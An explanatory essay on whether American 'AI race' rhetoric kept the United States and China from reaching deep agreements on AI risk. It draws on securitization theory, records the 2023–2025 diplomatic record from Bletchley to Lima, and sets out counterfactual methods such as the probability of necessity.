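# Would the United States and China have reached agreements on AI risk without threat narratives?

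## What does it mean to say that threat narratives blocked agreements on AI risk?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and some of its dangers threaten both. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the most capable systems will do what their makers intend. Criminals and terrorists can misuse them, and military AI could leave commanders with less time to think in a crisis. American politicians and technology executives nevertheless tend to describe AI as a race against China. They usually describe the goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work, or superintelligence, one that far surpasses them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. President Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS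 AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States.

Some researchers go further and argue that this narrative kept the two governments from agreeing on how to handle the AI risks they share. Testing that claim requires defining what kind of talk counts as a threat narrative and how much these researchers think it obstructed agreement.

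### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde define securitization as presenting an issue as an existential threat so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. They treat it as a speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for an utterance that does something as well as describing something. Saying "I promise", for example, makes a promise. Similarly, a minister who declares that the nation's survival is at stake claims powers that ministers do not ordinarily have.

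Their scheme has four main parts. Someone speaks, usually a political leader or an official but sometimes a company or a campaign group. The speaker names something whose survival is in danger (the "referent object"), such as a state, a way of life or the whole human species. The speaker asks for extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, emergency spending or a ban on trade. An audience, such as a parliament, the voters or an ally, has to go along with it. If a senator calls Chinese microchips a mortal danger and nobody accepts the claim, the senator has made only a "securitizing move" and has not securitized the issue.

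In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) applies the scheme to American warnings about Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware. The warnings present an ordinary commercial relationship as a threat that requires emergency measures. To work, they must persuade European firms, publics and policymakers, many of whom have a financial stake in the relationship and have had no bad experience with the equipment.

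Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue leaves emergency mode and returns to ordinary bargaining. Chip sales, for example, become a matter for trade lawyers again. Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred ordinary bargaining and regarded securitization as a failure to deal with a problem through normal politics.

They also deliberately set aside the question of whether a given threat is real. An army massing on the border may be a real danger that politicians also securitize. This matters for AI because most of the dispute over the "AI race" has been about whether the race exists, and a story's truth doesn't determine whether it wrecks a negotiation. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces talk of an AI cold war largely to securitization, with officials and commentators seeing a technology that has both civilian and military uses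 as key to national security. This explains where the talk comes from, but not how it affected diplomacy.

### Two kinds of security language

Race framing describes China as the threat and AI as a contest that one side must win. A standard example is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the series' central warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI, and notes that the essays have reportedly been influential in American policy circles.

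Shared-risk framing describes AI itself, accidents, or misuse by non-state groups as a danger to both countries. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and signed by many leading researchers. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

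Set out by the parts of the 1998 scheme, the two look much alike:

| | Aschenbrenner's essays | Center for AI Safety statement |
|---|---|---|
| What is in danger | The free world | Humanity |
| Where the danger comes from | China reaching AGI first | AI itself |
| Who has to accept it | Chiefly Washington | Governments in general |
| What should follow | A trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy | Priority on a par with preventing nuclear war |

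Race framing and warnings about AI itself both use the language of security, so a world "without threat narratives" could mean two different things. It could be a world without race framing, where warnings about AI itself remain and may even be more prominent. Or it could be a world where nobody describes AI as a matter of survival and governments treat it like any other industrial technology.

Something like the second attitude already exists. China's main economic planning body compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the *People's Daily*, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer. If both governments talked only like that, American speeches would be calmer, but the two sides would also have less reason to negotiate about catastrophe. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) write in *The three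 main doctrines on the future of AI* that people who see AI as a "standard" technological contest do not think it needs international coordination on the scale that nuclear proliferation does. So a critic who wants agreements on AI risk should want the first world, in which the two countries fear the technology instead of each other.

More talk of shared danger does not automatically cancel talk of a race, because many people fear both losing control of AI and losing the race to build it. Aschenbrenner takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent systems will pursue goals of their own, and concludes that America needs a comfortable lead, part of which it could use for extra safety work. Rendall and his co-authors quote a comparison with the Cold War by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In that comparison, some people thought it better to be dead than to lose to the Soviet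 Union, and officials in an AI race might likewise accept a serious risk of losing control of the technology rather than fall behind.

### The blocking claim and its two versions

The blocking claim is that race framing prevented US–China agreements on AI risk. The total version is that it prevented any such agreement. The partial version is that it delayed agreements or kept them shallow, so that they required little that the two states would not have done anyway.

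"Undermining cooperation" can mean that threat narratives prevented all agreements, or that they made agreements fewer or weaker, and writers easily confuse the two. A single agreement would disprove the stronger claim. The weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test, because however many agreements there were, its defenders can always reply that there would have been more, or better ones, without the narratives.

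### The case that race talk did damage

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, has argued longest for something like the blocking claim. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race. The dangers they considered included cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and they looked for other ways to frame AI development that would encourage collaboration. They wrote that the race rhetoric partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI.

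A similar worry soon appeared in the Washington defence world. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, described the "AI arms race" narrative as a mistaken view of the risks that also introduced significant new ones.

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes his case most fully in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction: The Rhetoric and Reality of the AI Race*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. The paper starts with the strongest version of the race story, in which AI speeds up AI research, so the leader pulls away from everyone else, and beyond some point the lead becomes permanent. Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that such a point may plausibly come. His objection is that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and almost nobody outside the West promotes the story in its stronger forms. The contest for AGI that does exist is mostly among companies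 based in the United States.

He adds that many of the most prominent people who say otherwise stand to benefit directly, through investment, lighter regulation and political influence. AI companies' submissions to the government are consistent with this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects several from the consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Rendall and colleagues think this resembles earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat. They quote the published version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, which concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

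The evidence about China is fairly concrete. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that the top leadership had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-type project. The state was focusing on spreading AI through the economy. The article in Transformer, whose author has also written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that the main blueprint for this effort, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does mention it, but only to state that the country will "explore" paths for its development. The government has also not moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme would need.

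All this supports calling the threat narrative a fiction, but it does not yet show that the narrative blocked agreements. Showing that requires an explanation of how the narrative prevented them, and proponents suggest several.

Threat narratives can block agreements most directly by presenting AGI as a prize that only one side can have. If the first country to reach AGI dominates for good, any restraint is a step towards defeat, and the two sides have nothing to bargain over. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the winner-takes-all character of the narrative "hamstrings prospects for global cooperation on AI".

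Race talk can also expose politicians who propose cooperation to attack. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, according to Transformer. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

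American threat narratives also made things harder for supporters of AI safety in China, though the evidence for this is thin. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in the summer of 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark at one meeting, but it is the kind of evidence needed to show that threat narratives blocked agreements, because it connects American words to the position of people in Beijing who might have wanted a deal.

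Finally, the threat narrative may be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously racing for superintelligence now, but might feel compelled to if it came to believe that America was.

It is harder to tell whether export controls are an effect of threat narratives or a separate obstacle to agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that American restrictions on advanced chips have affected cooperation on AI between the two countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list similar measures. The international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. A government could take such measures without describing AI as a race. If race framing produced them, their effects count as effects of that framing, but if officials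 would have taken them anyway, they are a rival explanation for the lack of agreements.

One argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* complicates the claim that threat narratives blocked agreements. Some officials expect superintelligence within years, while others think the idea is a fantasy. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that this lack of a common understanding is itself likely to undermine stable agreements. He asks whether nuclear deterrence could have worked if decision-makers had held wildly different beliefs about what a nuclear weapon could do. This obstacle would remain even if American politicians stopped presenting China as a threat.

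### The reply that the rivalry is real

Others think the rivalry between the United States and China causes the threat narratives, not the other way round. On their view, each state has good reason to fear the other's progress in AI, and people who use threat narratives are describing a real rivalry.

Mark Kennedy, director of the Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition, argued at a conference at Harvard in April 2025 that the world is dividing digitally and that "China is accelerating this divide" (Kennedy, 2025, *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*). He says that China's cybersecurity and data laws compel companies to share sensitive information with the state and to hide that they do so, and that its policy of fusing civilian and military research feeds an arms build-up that relies on AI. In his view, the United States has "rightly responded" by restricting exports of advanced chips and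 computing infrastructure. He calls the rivalry "a contest of systems". In his account, American policy is a response to Chinese conduct, so the laws, the weapons and the export controls would exist even if nobody had talked about a race.

This is close to realism in international relations theory. Realists, as Max summarises them, put security and survival above trade and technical cooperation, because states pursue power in a system with no authority over them. A government in that position has to consider what its rival can do. Even if Washington and Beijing used kinder language, neither would know how advanced the other's chips will be in five years.

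This side can point to a fair amount of evidence. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) records that Xi Jinping, without naming the United States, called on the country at a Politburo meeting in April 2025 to "secure a competitive edge in AI". CNAS's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) doubted the arms-race label but took it as plain that the United States, China and Russia were competing over military uses of AI and robotics. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese laboratories as doggedly pursuing the American leaders, sometimes closer and sometimes further behind.

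The news site Axios reported in January 2025 that senior Biden officials, speaking on background, said every move was meant to keep China from getting there first. The remark doesn't sound like it was meant for voters. It could support the realists by showing that experienced officials read the situation correctly, or it could show how far the industry's story had spread.

Aschenbrenner's position is bolder than Kennedy's because it includes a theory of how to reach an agreement. He wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence, or get so far ahead that nobody doubts it will win, and then offer China a deal. China would get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, it would accept common safety norms and limits on who may build such systems. If he is right, racing is the way to get a serious agreement, and people calling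 for talks now are doing so too early.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would not start a war to prevent an American victory. It also assumes that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without intolerable losses, and that an American government with such a lead would care about a safety regime. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. An American monopoly could also serve a dictator at home. The writer for the Lowy Institute doubts that the United States could keep such a lead. If American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, as other countries did with the atomic bomb. Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, add that knowledge about AI leaks out and that others copy it quickly. If they are right, the United States may never be safely ahead at a time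 when China is ready to sign.

These replies weaken Aschenbrenner's argument, but they weaken Kennedy's much less, because his does not depend on the race having a finish line. Kennedy and Ó hÉigeartaigh are largely discussing different subjects. Kennedy is describing data laws, armed forces and chips, while Ó hÉigeartaigh is describing a supposed sprint to superintelligence. China could be building AI for its military as fast as it can while taking little interest in AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also say that competition and rivalry are inevitable for now, and that other obstacles to cooperation exist. The remaining disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. It is about whether, given the same rivalry, the two governments would have made different choices if American leaders had described it differently.

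There is reason to doubt that race rhetoric closely determined policy. The Biden administration used the race to justify keeping advanced chips from China. The Trump administration kept the framing but, as Transformer describes, redefined victory as a world that runs on American technology, which became an argument for selling more abroad. It has repeatedly loosened the chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. If the same narrative can be used to justify opposite policies on chips, it may also be compatible with more than one policy on talks. This counts against the claim that threat narratives blocked agreements, and also against the view that the rhetoric simply reflects a fixed national interest.

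### What each version needs

The total version requires that race framing was in force whenever an agreement was within reach, that no agreement on AI risk was reached while it lasted, and that both governments would have been ready to sign something without it. But the two governments reached understandings on AI in 2026 while the race rhetoric continued, so anyone who defends the total version has to explain why these do not count as agreements on AI risk. The modest record of 2023 to 2025 raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

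The partial version asks for less, but it still has several conditions:

- Officials in both capitals were willing to agree earlier, or to accept more, than they did.
- Race framing reduced that willingness by some identifiable route, such as the political price of proposing talks or the weaker position of those in Beijing who wanted guardrails.
- The other obstacles would not have produced the same delay by themselves. These include military mistrust, disagreement about how dangerous AI is, and whichever export controls Washington would have imposed in any case.
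- Enough fear of the technology remained, once the fear of the rival had gone, to give the two sides something to negotiate about.

The realist reply holds only if the governments would have made the same choices however people described the rivalry, a condition its supporters seldom state. The realists would be wrong if the rhetoric changed while the balance of power stayed the same, and the two governments then reached an agreement that neither would otherwise have accepted.

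## What did the two governments agree on AI between 2023 and 2025?

The claim that race framing blocks all agreement on AI risk is false if Washington and Beijing reached even one such agreement while that framing was in force. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the two governments endorsed a multilateral declaration, promised each other talks, held one round of them, backed each other's resolutions at the United Nations and affirmed a single principle about nuclear weapons. In 2025 they held no official dialogue on AI.

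### Bletchley and Woodside

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They accepted that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and that people might fail to keep such systems in line with human intentions.

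China signed this statement, which framed AI risks as shared, but the commitments in it were loose. Governments resolved to build a common scientific understanding of the risks, write their own national policies and meet again in 2024. The drafters used "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times to qualify what countries might do, and added that national approaches could differ.

Two weeks later President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They also restarted military contacts and cooperation against fentanyl. The two governments described the purpose of the AI talks differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's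 *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) listed "government talks on AI" without mentioning risk or safety. Foreign Minister Wang Yi's summary for the press, *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023), placed the AI talks under global governance, next to climate change, and the military channels and the drugs working group under military and security matters.

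The two governments were already in dispute over chips at the meeting that created the AI talks. Xi complained about American export controls, investment screening and sanctions, which he called an attempt to contain China's development. Biden told him that his country would continue to prevent its advanced technology from being used against the United States.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed Xi and Wang were sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that both men were convinced "at a conceptual level" that AI called for cooperation. He thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process.

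### The Geneva talks

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names the American leaders as Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. They brought officials from the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. His delegation included officials from China's science and industry ministries, its main economic planning body, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

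The two governments had announced different agendas. The White House said they would exchange views on the risks of advanced AI systems and how each government sought to address them. The Chinese foreign ministry added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). According to TechCentral, American officials stressed before the meeting that Washington's policies were not up for negotiation. That would have ruled out negotiating export controls, if those were Beijing's concern.

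Afterwards the two sides issued separate summaries instead of a joint statement. Both called the discussion constructive. Watson said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese government's account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), omits this complaint. According to that account, the Chinese side called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American "restrictions and repression" in the field, which Watson did not mention. Neither summary alone shows that each government had criticised the other, but PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* draws on both.

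Four people who attended the talks later told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) attributes the failure to mismatched expectations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

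MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame a mismatch between the delegations, and advise both governments to pair senior officials with technical specialists next time. The mismatch was probably less stark than they suggest, since Watson lists several technical agencies in the Chinese delegation. (MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which neither government mentioned in its summary.) Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the mismatch more precisely. The foreign ministry's America desk led the Chinese delegation, with support from the technical agencies, because Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing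 risk.

Two American officials disagree about whether the Chinese delegation really thought loss of control was a remote worry or was bargaining. Sullivan thinks the view was sincere. He says Chinese officials were less persuaded than Americans that AGI was coming, and so found talk of misaligned systems "a bit abstract". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claims. Chinese officials certainly knew the argument, because Beijing had endorsed a warning about loss of control at Bletchley six months earlier. But endorsing a warning alongside 27 other countries commits a government to little, and doesn't show that anyone in Beijing was seriously worried.

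The Chinese officials' motives matter for the claim that threat narratives blocked an agreement. If they thought the danger was remote, gentler American language would not have given them a reason to negotiate about it. If they were mainly angry about chip controls, the claim depends largely on whether race framing produced those controls. Nearly all the detailed testimony comes from the American side, which had some interest in blaming the Chinese delegation.

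The two governments never held a second round of talks under Biden. When Sullivan visited Wang near Beijing in late August 2024, they agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese account in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. This set no date, and the American election was ten weeks away. In his later accounts, Sullivan does not explain why the round never happened. The poor first round, the approaching change of government and the general state of relations are all plausible reasons. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international affairs, observed a week after the Geneva meeting that nobody can fully separate talks on AI from the wider relationship.

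### Two resolutions and a sentence about nuclear weapons

The two governments had more success at the United Nations, where less was at stake. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. Neither resolution is binding. Still, each government could have withheld its support, and both mentioned the exchange when their presidents next met.

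Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The main result on AI, which takes up one sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), was that both presidents endorsed keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The United States had wanted this agreement for some time. It adopted a similar rule for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported that Sullivan, in a 2023 speech, proposed a global accord to keep a human in the loop for any nuclear launch. In Lima, a reporter said that China had recently declined to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that, in the reporter's description, ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and Sullivan was asked whether the Chinese position had changed.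 He replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

The sentence doesn't mention AI, but both governments put it in a passage about AI, so the connection is clear enough. Its scope is narrow, however. The Los Angeles Times later overstated it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes early warning and the analysis of incoming data. A president could keep the final decision and still depend on AI for all the information behind it.

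Beijing published two accounts of what the leaders had agreed. The Chinese foreign ministry's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), included the nuclear sentence but left out the need to address AI risks and improve safety, and the need for prudence in military AI, both of which the White House had included. Less than four hours later, the ministry's spokesperson released *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both points. Anyone who compared only the first Chinese account with the American one would wrongly conclude that Beijing had refused the safety language.

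There are other signs that China was reluctant. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* noted that the Chinese ministry had left the nuclear sentence to the very end of the main body, and recalled reports that the Americans had been pushing China to agree. The position of a sentence is weak evidence, and Sullivan's own account is better. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the simple-looking sentence took more than a year to negotiate and that the Chinese are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would be visibly departing from its partner's position by agreeing to it with Washington.

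Russia's position had little to do with how Americans talked about AI and would have made the Lima agreement difficult anyway. Chinese scepticism is harder to separate from race framing. Beijing has long distrusted American security proposals, but hearing that it is in a race with the United States gives it more reason to question why its competitor is proposing limits.

Sullivan did not present the Lima agreement as a response to an emergency. He told reporters at the time that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in those fields.

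### No official dialogue in 2025

Sullivan also said in Lima that he had no assurances that the next administration would continue the work. He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue, but found its approach "far more laissez-faire" and its members not particularly interested. Geopolitechs likewise describes Washington as lukewarm after Trump's return, and says that the two governments' dealings on AI centred on chip controls and computing power. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing declaration and the United States did not, so that year the two governments did not reach even the kind of agreement made at Bletchley. In September 2026, a Jewish World Review columnist writing about plans to resume talks called the gap a "two-year halt" in official engagement on AI safety.

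Sullivan says the Trump administration let the dialogue lapse because it disliked the idea of managing AI at all. A government that doesn't want to restrict AI at home has little to offer in talks about restricting it abroad, whatever it thinks of China. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave the Los Angeles Times a different reason in May 2026. He saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they believed in "a winner-takes-all race" that the United States had to win by moving faster. This is nearly identical to the blocking claim, and Mehta is well placed to hear what officials say. But neither man was inside the administration, and their explanations could both be true, since people who already dislike regulation can use a race with China as an argument against it.

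### Thin and deep agreements

How much all this matters depends on how one measures an agreement. *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, proposed looking at how much a treaty asks of the states that sign it. Other scholars had observed that states keep most of the treaties they sign, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people suppose. Downs and his co-authors replied that states may comply so well because they mostly sign treaties that ask little of them, much as nearly every driver would obey a speed limit of 300 kilometres an hour.

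They therefore measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. An agreement is thin if states would have done most of what it requires anyway. Deeper agreements usually need stronger enforcement, because each side gains more by cheating. Depth is also separate from legal form, so a binding treaty can be thin, and an informal agreement between two leaders can change what their countries do.

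| | What the governments undertook | What they did differently as a result | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | To study the risks and write their own policies | Nothing specific that the text required | Thin |
| Woodside | To hold talks on AI | Held one meeting | Thin |
| Geneva talks | Nothing | Nothing beyond the meeting itself | No agreement |
| UN resolutions | To support each other's non-binding texts | Co-sponsored them | Thin |
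| Lima statement | To keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Said so together; no known change to either arsenal | Thin |

The Lima statement is the hardest to classify. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but not adherence to the policy. Each government thought human control was a good idea for its own reasons, and neither made its restraint conditional on the other's. By the 1996 definition, the statement is therefore thin, since both governments would presumably have kept humans in charge without it.

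Sullivan's year of negotiation is consistent with this, because a policy can be hard to announce even when it is easy to follow. China had to accept an American proposal and publicly separate itself from Russia, which were real concessions, though not about AI. In 2024 neither government seems to have wanted to do what it promised not to do, but the statement could constrain them more over time. If hypersonic missiles or faster cyberattacks someday tempt a general to automate part of a launch decision, a public promise between presidents might be an obstacle.

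MacCarthy and Schonander regard this as a strength. They want the two governments to act in parallel, each adopting safety measures because it sees the need for them rather than in exchange for concessions. Thin agreements are useful on this view, and also on Sullivan's, since he describes the Lima agreement as something to build on. But an agreement that only confirms existing policies cannot remove any danger those policies create.

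The two governments therefore did reach an agreement on AI risk in these years. The Lima agreement was about nuclear weapons, but both governments treated it as an outcome on AI, and in the same passage they affirmed the need to deal with the risks of AI systems. Race language was present while the Lima agreement was being negotiated. Sullivan, who speaks for the American side of it, describes the two countries as competitors in an "AI race" and says he worked hard in office to keep the United States ahead.

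The two governments did not reach a deep agreement, which is the outcome the blocking claim has to explain. A deep agreement might have limited how each side trained its most powerful models, or required each to let the other check its safety tests before release. It would have needed some way to detect cheating, which Sullivan thinks is much harder with algorithms than with missiles. The bargain that came closest to such an agreement in these years was "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its export controls and Beijing would commit to stronger safety measures. Each would have given up something it wanted to keep. Singer says the idea was rejected in 2024 and thinks it should be rejected in 2026 too.

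## How can a claim about what would have happened otherwise be judged?

The two governments did not reach a deep agreement on AI risk, and the blocking claim is that race framing was the reason. More documents about what Washington and Beijing did can't settle this by themselves, because the claim is also about what they would have done if American leaders had talked about AI differently. Political scientists, statisticians and courts have long dealt with claims like this. They can't prove them, but they have decent ways to sort the plausible ones from the rest.

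### Why a causal claim needs an imagined case

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that political scientists rely on counterfactuals all the time, often without admitting it. He wrote that when experiments are impossible, there are only two ways to support a causal claim. An analyst can imagine the same situation without the supposed cause and work out whether the outcome would still have happened, or look for real situations that are similar in the important respects but lack the cause.

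Fearon explains the need for extra cases in terms of degrees of freedom, which equal the number of cases minus the number of possible causes under study, minus one. The US–China talks on AI are one case. If race framing is the only possible cause considered, there are 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 degrees of freedom, and each additional possible cause, such as chip controls or military mistrust, lowers the number by one. When the number is negative, the evidence cannot distinguish one possible cause from another, so the analyst has to add cases, whether real or imagined.

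Real cases used for comparison may differ from the original in some way that also affects the outcome. For example, rivals who feel fairly safe from each other might both talk more calmly and sign more agreements. Calm talk and agreements would then go together even if the talk had no effect. The feeling of safety would be a confounder, a factor that produces both the supposed cause and the outcome. To rule this out, the analyst has to believe that if those rivals had talked differently, nothing else relevant about them would have differed. Fearon points out that this belief is itself a counterfactual. So comparing AI with climate diplomacy or the Cold War still requires imagining histories that never happened.

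Imagined cases have a more obvious problem, which is that it is hard to know what would have happened. Sometimes the answer is clear. In Fearon's example, nobody needs a survey to conclude that a gunshot through the heart caused a death. The answer is seldom that clear in diplomacy.

Some facts also pass the counterfactual test without being worth calling causes. Pascal suggested that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, Antony might not have fallen for her and the history of the West might have been different. But it would be odd to conclude that her nose caused the First World War. One of Fearon's answers is that her nose made the war no more likely than countless other things that could have followed, whereas a real cause steers events towards the particular outcome. Similarly, the Geneva talks wouldn't have happened if nobody had invented the transistor, but its invention doesn't explain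 why they went badly.

### The probability of necessity

Courts face the single-case problem whenever someone sues over an illness. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) gives the example of Anders, who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after receiving a vaccine. A court would usually ask whether he would have fallen ill "but for" the vaccine. According to the paper, nobody can observe the answer, because there is no unvaccinated Anders to examine. The best anyone can do is estimate a probability from data on similar people.

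The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this idea a formal definition, the probability of necessity (PN). Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as

PN = P(Y<sub>x′</sub> = false | X = true, Y = true)

Here X is the supposed cause, Y is the outcome, and Y<sub>x′</sub> is what the outcome would have been without the cause. The vertical bar means "given that". PN is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened.

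For the blocking claim, X is that people framed AI as a race from 2023 to 2025, and Y is that the United States and China had no deep agreement at the end of 2025. Both are true, so PN is the chance that the two governments would have reached a deep agreement if nobody had framed AI as a race. The partial version of the claim also covers delay, and the same formula applies with a more modest Y, such as that the governments held no second round of talks in 2024.

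An imaginary experiment shows why this number is so hard to find. In it, 200 pairs of rival powers each negotiate over a dangerous technology, and a coin toss gives half of the pairs leaders who use race framing. The results are as follows.

| | Deep agreement | No deep agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs with race framing | 10 | 90 |
| 100 pairs without it | 40 | 60 |

Because the coin made the two groups alike, the first group would have done about as well as the second if its leaders had avoided race framing, with about 40 pairs agreeing instead of 10. So race framing caused at least 30 of the 90 failures, and PN is at least 30/90, or 33%. PN could be higher, because race framing might have scared some of the 10 successful pairs into a deal they would not otherwise have made. If that were true of all 10, all 40 agreements without race framing would have come from the 90 pairs that failed,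 and PN would be 40/90, or 44%.

So even an ideal experiment on 200 pairs of great powers, if one were possible, would give a range instead of a single number. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that the probability depends on two events that nobody can observe together. Here, those are the outcomes for the same pair of rivals with and without race framing. Extra assumptions can narrow the range. If race framing never helps any pair to agree, PN in the example is exactly 33%. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes that it can turn a range into a single value. But it isn't a safe assumption here, since Aschenbrenner thinks that racing ahead will eventually bring China to negotiate.

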